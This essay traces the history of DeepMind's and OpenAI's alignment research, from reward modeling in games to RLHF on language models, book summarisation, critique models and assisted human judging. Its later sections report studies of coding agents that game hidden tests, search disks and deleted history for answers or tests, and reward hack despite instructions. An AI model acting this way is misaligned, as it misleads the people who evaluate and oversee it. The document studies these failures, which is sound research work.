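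He based this preference on a prediction that people would want to build agents, so safety researchers couldn't restrict themselves to systems that answer questions. He said that doing most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard is a clearly scoped reinforcement learning problem, although the reward function is unclear. Leike and colleagues had started their 2018 agenda from the same problem. OpenAI's language team had instead started with a text predictor that already worked and needed correcting.

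Leike also had a background in reinforcement learning. He wrote his PhD under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI predicts what its environment will do next by running every possible computer program and weighting the results, then searches all possible sequences of actions for the best one. Nobody could build it, but Leike thought it showed that the reinforcement learning problem has a solution, if one accepts that problem as the right way to frame general intelligence. DeepMind's Atari agents and AlphaGo then convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising, and he switched from theory to experiments.

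He also believed that safety researchers should be part of the project that builds artificial general intelligence and understand its technology in detail. In 2019 he said that nobody knew whether deep reinforcement learning would produce such a system, and that safety researchers should plan for the possibility that it would. When the interviewer asked how he would spend a billion dollars on safety, he said he would fund a mixture of approaches but spend more than most people would on experiments with the deep reinforcement learning systems of the day.

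This is good evidence because the team's leader gave the reason while the work was going on. But the reason doesn't fully explain the choice. Much of what people do with a mouse and keyboard is writing, and a language model also makes a sequence of decisions, one per token. None of the five DeepMind studies from 2018 to 2022 had an agent do office work on a computer. Leike described his team as having "a special focus on agents", which is a difference of emphasis rather than an argument against language models.

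*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton, Everitt and other DeepMind researchers, offers a related explanation for the whole field. Tom Everitt had also co-written the 2018 agenda. The paper observes that alignment research had mostly assumed a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf, often physically, as a cleaning robot does. One of its examples is a set of simple grid worlds that Leike and others had designed in 2017 for safety tests. The paper suggests that text-only systems had received less attention perhaps because researchers thought such systems could do little serious harm, a view it traces to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

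That may well describe DeepMind, but it can't explain why DeepMind stayed with games and control longer than OpenAI did. Amodei later led the development of GPT-2 and co-wrote OpenAI's first paper on training language models with human preferences.

### A score to check against

Games have a practical advantage over text because researchers can hide the score from an agent and then use it to check the agent's performance. To evaluate its summaries, OpenAI had to rely on labellers whose judgement its researchers came to doubt.

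Leike told the Future of Life Institute that benchmarks such as the Atari games and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had driven much of the recent progress in machine learning. He wanted safety benchmarks to have the same effect. If it's easy to see whether a method has improved, more people will work on it, and they can publish the result or get a job because of it. He compared this to reward modeling, which also depends on results being easy to evaluate. But he thought that some long-term problems, such as an agent that changes its own reward, would need environments too complex for the agents of the time to learn.

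However, he never gave the lack of a score as a reason to avoid text. That explanation is an inference, and it fits some of DeepMind's work better than the rest. It fits Atari very well and the 3D arena fairly well, since researchers could count the apples an agent ate and the times it fell off. It fits the robot arm and the Playhouse agents less well, because the arm had no built-in score and people had to judge whether the Playhouse agents had succeeded. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a later DeepMind paper on a chatbot, groups language with robotics as areas where no program can compute the objective. DeepMind's researchers were evidently willing to work without a score when the task interested them enough.

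### The company's bet on experience

DeepMind as a company had also committed to reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that neuroscience had given the field useful directions early on, including reinforcement learning and combining it with deep learning. One result of DeepMind's early work was experience replay, the technique that gave the 2018 Atari agents a memory of past steps.

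The commitment was still there in 2021, when David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues published the essay "Reward is enough". They argued that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich environment could develop the abilities people associate with intelligence, including language.

Hassabis also had doubts about language models, which he discussed with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in meetings over nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) quotes DeepMind's founding business plan, which listed "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis thought a machine would have to experience the world to understand it, through either a robot body or a game-like simulation.

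Hassabis explained this with a thought experiment. A system that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but it might not understand that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to pick one up. AI systems of the 1990s had a similar problem. A database could record that a dog has legs, but nothing connected the word "legs" to the part of a picture that shows them. Researchers call this the grounding problem, and Hassabis told Mallaby it was "the first thing I misjudged". He now thinks language is more grounded than he had assumed. He also partly credits human feedback, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers have experienced the world and the model learns grounding from them.

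If that is right, the method DeepMind helped invent was part of the answer to its founder's objection to language models. It can't have been a large part, though, since GPT-2 needed only a few thousand labels to change its style.

Hassabis also doubted that anyone could collect enough data. Five or ten years earlier, he would have guessed that describing the range of possible human behaviour takes something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet holds about 14 trillion words, or roughly 10¹³, and those turned out to cover most of that range. The units differ, but converting words to bits would not close the gap. He calls language models "unreasonably effective" because he would have expected training on that much text to produce something far worse.

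The business plan shows that the scepticism was there from the start. The rest of this evidence is hindsight, and an honest intellectual mistake is one of the more flattering explanations for being late. But DeepMind's use of language in its reward learning work also fits the scepticism. The agents that built shapes from blocks, followed instructions in 3D worlds or fetched things in the Playhouse all used words that referred to things they could see and act on.

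This explanation has two gaps. First, nothing here connects Hassabis's opinion to the choices of Leike's team, and Leike described DeepMind's approach to safety as a portfolio of very different projects. Second, OpenAI had made much the same commitment to reinforcement learning. When Irving (2019) listed the kinds of capabilities work at OpenAI in an April talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, he put the video game Dota and robotics under "hero" tasks, meaning hard tasks to attempt and learn from along the way. Natural language came further down, next to theorem proving. Enthusiasm for reinforcement learning therefore doesn't distinguish the two companies, though doubt about learning from text alone might.

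Despite that doubt, DeepMind also had a tradition more favourable to language models. AIXI relies on prediction as much as on planning, and a language model trains by predicting what comes next. When DeepMind's researchers eventually presented a large language model, they cited earlier work linking prediction and data compression with intelligence. One of their references was a 2007 paper by Hutter and Shane Legg. Legg co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2018 agenda.

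### When DeepMind had a large language model

That model was Gopher, which *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described in December 2021. It has 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. DeepMind had collected the web text for Gopher in November 2020, and its documentation dates the model to December 2020, about a year before the paper appeared.

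By that date OpenAI's customers had been using GPT-3 for about six months, and OpenAI's first results with GPT-2 and human preferences were more than a year old. A safety team at DeepMind that wanted to fine-tune a very large model couldn't have used Gopher any earlier or built a similar model by itself. Gopher's parameters and the other numbers needed to train it took up 2.5 terabytes, around 160 times the memory attached to one core of Google's TPUv3 chips. More than a dozen people worked on the training infrastructure, including splitting the model across chips.

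But OpenAI's 2019 experiments had used a far smaller model. Rae and colleagues list several pre-Gopher models that were larger than the one OpenAI used, including Google's 11-billion-parameter T5. OpenAI had also made GPT-2 publicly downloadable by the end of 2019. If Leike's team had wanted to repeat the summary experiments in early 2020, it could have found a model to start from.

The lack of a large language model therefore explains why DeepMind had no equivalent of InstructGPT in 2020, but not why it ran no small experiments. That lack may also have resulted from the company's outlook rather than being a separate cause, since DeepMind's leader doubted language models and the company had less reason to spend a year of engineering on one.

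### Irving and Leike change places

Jan Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on reinforcement learning from human feedback and recursive reward modeling before he joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). At OpenAI he helped lead the work on InstructGPT. He was also involved in developing ChatGPT and aligning GPT-4, according to *Jan Leike*, a short profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

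Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models, moved the other way, from OpenAI to DeepMind. He was still at OpenAI when he gave his talk in April 2019, and the preference paper that September lists him there. He had joined DeepMind by the time its researchers designed Gopher, in late 2020 at the latest. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls leading OpenAI's Reflection Team and later DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team.

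In 2022 he told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that he had continued his OpenAI work on language at DeepMind by scaling up models and then tuning them for safety methods. His first work there was purely on language.

He was closely involved in Gopher. In the list of contributions, Rae and colleagues credit him with work on the model's design, low-precision arithmetic, use in dialogue and the discussion of safety, and they give his address for feedback on the model. The safety discussion resembles his argument at OpenAI about people and machines talking problems through. Rae and colleagues call the use of language models for safety "a central motivation of our work".

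Irving's move may well explain why DeepMind's alignment work on language began when it did. It's a weaker explanation for why the work hadn't begun earlier, unless nobody else at DeepMind was pushing for it. Gopher's paper has 80 authors, including Hassabis, so one new colleague can't account for the whole project. The release of GPT-3 fits the timing equally well, and it changed minds elsewhere, even at OpenAI.

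Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on language models, so he probably had not firmly rejected them as a place to study alignment. His remark about being part of the project that builds general intelligence may be a better guide to his views. In 2019 he saw that project as deep reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and after GPT-3 he may have thought it was more likely to be a language model. This is a guess based on the dates and one comment in an interview.

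### Little pressure to change

Leike said in 2019 that reward modeling had worked on every problem his team gave it. The team therefore had no failure in games or simulated worlds that forced it to look elsewhere. The safety work he most looked forward to was experiments on a prototype agent that plans with a learned model of the world, which would also have used a reward model.

DeepMind also faced little commercial pressure. It had no customers for Gopher, while OpenAI had to make GPT-3 do what its customers asked. Rae and colleagues write that Gopher was intended for DeepMind's own researchers and that the company would not make it public.

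Success can make a team comfortable where it is, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind and OpenAI chose differently. OpenAI's researchers had shared the success of 2017 and still moved to language, because debate and amplification needed it. DeepMind's team also had a reason to move, though perhaps it didn't feel that reason strongly enough. Recursive reward modeling still lacked a suitable task, and as Rae and colleagues noted in the Gopher paper, OpenAI found one in language when it used the method to summarise whole books.

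### How the difference ended

Kenton and colleagues made the case for language in March 2021, a few weeks or months after Leike had left. They defined language agents as systems that can act only by producing text, and gave several reasons to work on aligning them:

- GPT-3 had shown how quickly language models were improving.
- A system limited to text is easier to control than one that acts physically, although it might persuade people to give it more access.
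- Explanations in words are easier for people to understand than explanations from a robot.
- Language systems might become capable sooner than researchers had expected, and companies can release software faster than physical products.

The points about control and explanation would have been just as true in 2018, but the speed of progress was new. This suggests that Kenton and colleagues were persuaded in large part by GPT-3. They used it as their main example even though DeepMind had a larger model, still unpublished, that dated from three months before their paper.

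In 2022 DeepMind researchers and others published a method for using one language model to find another's faults. Irving told Filan that the first model writes perhaps a million questions, the second answers them, and a classifier picks out the answers that look harmful, so people need to check only those. The method resembles the adversarial training that the 2018 agenda proposed for reward models.

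GopherCite, also from 2022, was a version of Gopher that supported its answers with quotations from sources. Irving wanted it partly for debate. An argument between two machines must eventually rest on facts the judge can check. Few interesting questions can be settled with facts everybody already knows, so quotations help by giving the judge more facts to check.

In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues applied the full method to dialogue by training a chatbot, Sparrow, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in separate conversations they tried to make Sparrow break one rule, such as not making threatening statements. It broke the rule in 8 percent of those conversations. One reward model predicted rule violations, others predicted which replies people preferred, and the policy was trained on both. Sparrow could also search the web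 and show raters its evidence, so they didn't have to check every claim themselves.

By then DeepMind no longer treated agents and language models as alternatives. In a 2022 job advertisement, DeepMind wrote that its Scalable Alignment Team worked primarily with large language models, because they let people and machines communicate and because they could themselves cause harm. The advertisement described a default way to build an AI agent, which was to train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it into an agent that does useful tasks, as judged by people. This plan would turn the language models OpenAI had wanted into the agents Leike had wanted. DeepMind also continued to work in simulated worlds, and published its largest study of human feedback in the Playhouse two months after Sparrow.

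### Which explanations hold up?

The timing of this change helps to test the explanations. Between Leike's interview in December 2019 and the paper by Kenton and colleagues in March 2021, GPT-3 appeared, Irving joined DeepMind, and the company built Gopher. Text still had no true score, reward modeling still worked in simulated worlds, and DeepMind still hadn't given up on reinforcement learning. The table ranks the explanations by the strength of the evidence that each influenced DeepMind's course.

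| Explanation | Best evidence | Documented or inferred? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's goal was to build agents | Leike's interview, 2019 | Documented at the time | The goal also covers writing text |
| The company's leader doubted that text was enough | Business plan, and Hassabis's later account | Doubts documented, mostly in hindsight; effect on the safety team inferred | No direct link to the team's choices |
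| The main advocate of language was at OpenAI | Irving's positions and his role in Gopher | Move documented; effect inferred | GPT-3 appeared in the same period |
| DeepMind had no very large language model | Gopher's dates | Dates documented; effect inferred | Smaller models were available |
| Games are easier to measure | Hidden-score experiments, Leike on benchmarks | Advantage documented; motive inferred | Robots and the Playhouse had no score |
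| Nothing forced a change | Leike on how well reward modeling worked | Success documented; effect inferred | OpenAI shared the early success and still moved |

Leike's explanation ranks first because it is the only one that someone on the team gave as a reason at the time. The doubts about text and the late arrival of Gopher are probably connected, since the company's leaders decided which large models to build. Both also affected the safety team's options, regardless of what Leike thought. In 2019 the advanced systems most readily available at DeepMind were agents, while those at OpenAI included GPT-2.

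## What did each choice make possible, and what did it cost?

Summarising whole books gave OpenAI the test of recursive reward modeling that Jan Leike had been unable to find in 2019. A person needs many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it, but OpenAI's models could already summarise short texts well.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. Leike and Paul Christiano managed their team. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins about a dozen of these summaries, the model summarises the result, and this repeats until one summary is left. Books of several hundred thousand words need about three rounds of combining.

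People trained the model at every level of summary, first by writing example summaries and then by comparing pairs of the model's attempts. People judging an upper-level summary read only the summaries below it. Reading the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15 percent got a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were clearly worse on average and often read like a list of events.

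The ratings also bear on the agenda's open question of whether errors accumulate. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors adding up from level to level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Part of the drop may also be because the people who rated whole-book summaries had read the book and could notice what was missing. Training on the upper levels didn't help, since a model trained on only the opening passages and one summary of them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree.

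Wu and colleagues say their method counts as recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help the person judge the higher ones. But in Leike's description, one agent does the whole task and the user splits up only the judging. In Wu's method, the model that writes the final summary hasn't read the book and sees the same lower summaries as the judge. If one of those summaries contains the false marriage proposal, the judge can't detect the error and may reward a final summary that repeats it. A model that read the whole book would have been a closer match, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

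The project also tested whether comparisons are a better use of people's time than writing examples, which OpenAI's 2020 study of Reddit summaries had left open because of the cost. The same labellers did both, and a comparison took them a third as long as writing a summary. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well.

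### A critic for the judge

Leike had illustrated the recursive idea with a planner and a critic that names the plan's largest weakness. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, again including Leike, built something close to that critic in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). OpenAI's labellers looked for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Those who also saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50 percent more flaws than those who did not. They found flaws in 78 percent of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54 percent for labellers without critiques.

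Labellers given critiques might list more flaws simply because they accept bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of the criticisms valid in both cases, 71 and 73 percent. The critiques did help, although labellers using them still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

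A critic is also useful only if it mentions the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but there was no clear sign that explaining was catching up with detecting. This is a problem for Leike's scheme, in which the user considers a single objection and trusts that the critic has not detected a worse flaw.

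The study left out the recursive step. Its critic learned by imitating human critiques rather than from a reward, and the researchers did not use the assisted judgements to train another model. They had first tried to help labellers choose between two answers, the usual kind of judgement in reward modeling, but found that harder to work with. Neither the book project nor the critique project carried out the full 2018 proposal. The book project trained a model on assisted judgements but divided up the task itself, while the critique project had the right kind of helper but did not use it to train a model.

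OpenAI nevertheless made the proposal central to its plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, states, "Currently our main direction is based on RRM", or recursive reward modeling. Its examples include the book summaries, the critiques and a model that browses the web and quotes its sources. It also warns that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant. DeepMind had published the idea, but OpenAI built working parts of it first, using language models.

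### Rebuilding the true score

The price of moving to text was the loss of the true score. Every check needed new human judgements, which made it expensive to study how a policy exploits its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by replacing the people with another reward model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and declared its scores to be the truth. They call it the "gold" reward model.
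2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on those comparisons, as they would on human ones.
4. A language model was optimised against a smaller reward model, and the gold model scored the results.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n responses and keeps the one that a smaller reward model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score, which came from a larger reward model standing in for human judgement, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

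Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, then follows these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gains. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own.

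Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models reached higher peaks, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, so it didn't make optimisation any safer, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. If α and β stay constant, dividing the same distance into k rounds with a new reward model each time adds βd log k to the final gold score. They didn't test this, but it agrees with the Atari result that reward models need continued feedback.

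The gold model is a synthetic oracle, like the ones used on Atari. Such oracles can show how far a policy drifts from what the labels reward, but not whether the labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing the 2017 robot that only appeared to grasp a ball.

Methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, still have the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in them. It also notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how many labels to buy.

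### What simulated worlds offered

DeepMind could study accidents and tampering in its 3D arena, where an agent could fall off an edge or interfere with the system that computed its reward. OpenAI's summarisation task offered little chance to study these problems, because a model that only writes summaries can't do either.

The drawback was that people could judge agents' behavior in these worlds without help, so DeepMind had no reason to try the recursive step there. Its focus on agents became more relevant to language models once developers began training those models to act.

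### Language models with tools

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and look at the results before deciding what to do next. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers commonly train such models. The agent gets a past version of a software project and a description of a problem that programmers later fixed. It earns a reward if its solution passes hidden tests. This method scales well because it needs no human judgement.

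This again gives text a score that a program can check, but the score has the same weakness as the one in CoastRunners, because an agent can pass the tests without solving the problem. Some projects in the training data also still contain the later fix in their stored history, and an agent can earn the reward by finding it.

Gui tested whether models look for the answer even when it isn't there. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, each made three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks on projects such as the Linux kernel. Gui had removed the later history, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models looked for later versions of the code, then for deleted data in the project's raw storage, and finally across the whole disk for a newer copy or the hidden tests.

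These attempts were rare on easy problems, and Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke them, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in everyday use. Some of the counting is also debatable. The most serious category includes listing installed software packages, which an engineer might do for honest reasons, especially in the task that involved fixing a package's dependencies. Gui argues that the models learned to cheat in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment tested finished models, so it can't show where the habit came from.

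Cheating can also make a model's abilities impossible to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and over 270 hours if it counts as success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The Decoder also reports that METR does not trust these figures.

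Telling a model not to cheat may not be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer probably intended.

Training a model to have good values first may not be enough either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, including versions given "character training" meant to instill particular rules or values. The researchers trained these models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that can be hacked, then used new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Character training didn't prevent the reward hacking.

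In these coding cases the reward came from a program, but learned reward models still cause problems too. In an example from MIRI, one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and the habit spread when OpenAI used their outputs to train further models. This did much less harm than faulty software might, but it is the same kind of failure as the Atari agent that earned reward for shooting past spiders.

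In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, developers can reduce reward hacking well below the level METR saw in June.

Coding agents also bring back the problem of unacceptable outcomes. In Gui's experiment, the disk search reached only a disposable container. On a programmer's own computer, Gui notes, the same commands would reach private files and passwords. Developers limit this risk with software that asks the user before an agent does anything outside its normal permissions. Many coding agents also have a mode in which they can only read files and propose a plan. Leike and colleagues had suggested both kinds of safeguard in 2018, proposing to block some actions and to divide an agent into one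 part that writes a readable plan and another that carries it out, optionally after the user approves it.

### How much does help improve human judgement?

Google DeepMind now studies assisted judging with language models as well. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better. Using a majority vote of human raters for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

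Giving these raters the AI's search results and quotations raised accuracy to 91.3 percent, or about 38 more sentences judged correctly. The evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow its mistakes. The researchers also tried a simple form of debate that showed raters one argument for each verdict, but it made no difference. In a later round, the raters had more practice and were much more accurate, and the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

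This is only one layer of help. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested several. Some people answered exam questions, others compared two answers and gave their own verdict (a critique), others compared two of those critiques, and so on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level. The "vote" columns show a majority vote at that level, with enough voters that the total effort was about the same as answering seven times.

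| Level | Maths | Maths, vote | English reading | English reading, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66 | 86 | 49 | 57 |
| Critique | 83 | 88 | 58 | 63 |
| Critique of critiques | 91 | 91 | 61 | 63 |
| One level higher | 94 | 94 | 67 | 67 |

Accuracy rises at every level, but much of the gain comes from the extra work. In maths, people reach 86 percent accuracy by answering and voting alone, so the layers of critique add about 8 points, or five questions out of 64.

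The results were less clear when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. People were still more accurate when judging with critiques than when answering alone, but adding the highest level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of four tests. Wen and colleagues also found that AI models gained little from critiquing critiques themselves. However, these tests used small models such as Qwen2.5, and today's models are far more capable.

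In one of the agenda's examples, Leike and colleagues imagined an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a second agent reviews the paper to help the user judge it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined a similar use of AI by having 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The best human reviewer's points were correct 92.3 percent of the time, and the three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues, and all three did better overall than the lowest-rated human reviewer. They would therefore be useful to someone able to spot the wrong criticisms.

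### Which expectations from 2018 held?

As expected, judging has proved easier than doing for many ordinary tasks, and the book project measured the difference in working time. But people aren't always the best judges, since the AI in DeepMind's fact-checking study was more accurate than the average rater.

Another goal of the agenda was for alignment to take so few resources that nobody would have a reason to skip it. The first commercial systems met this goal. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 percent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

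Leike and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning would train agents to do valuable work on a computer, but less right about what that training would start from. Their agenda mentioned pretraining only in passing, while the coding agents were built on models that had first learned to predict text.

The DeepMind researchers hoped that one good reward model would solve a whole class of safety problems, but that hasn't happened. Developers often train coding agents on programmed tests instead, and rely on permissions and sandboxes to contain them. When agents cheat on these tests, it supports the agenda's premise that a programmed reward usually captures only part of what people want, and isn't evidence against learned rewards.

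Errors did accumulate, as feared, in the one large test, which was on books. In several studies, a single layer of assistance helped people judge better, usually by a modest amount. None of these studies involved training a series of agents, each helping to judge the next on a different and harder task, so the central claim of recursive reward modeling remains untested.
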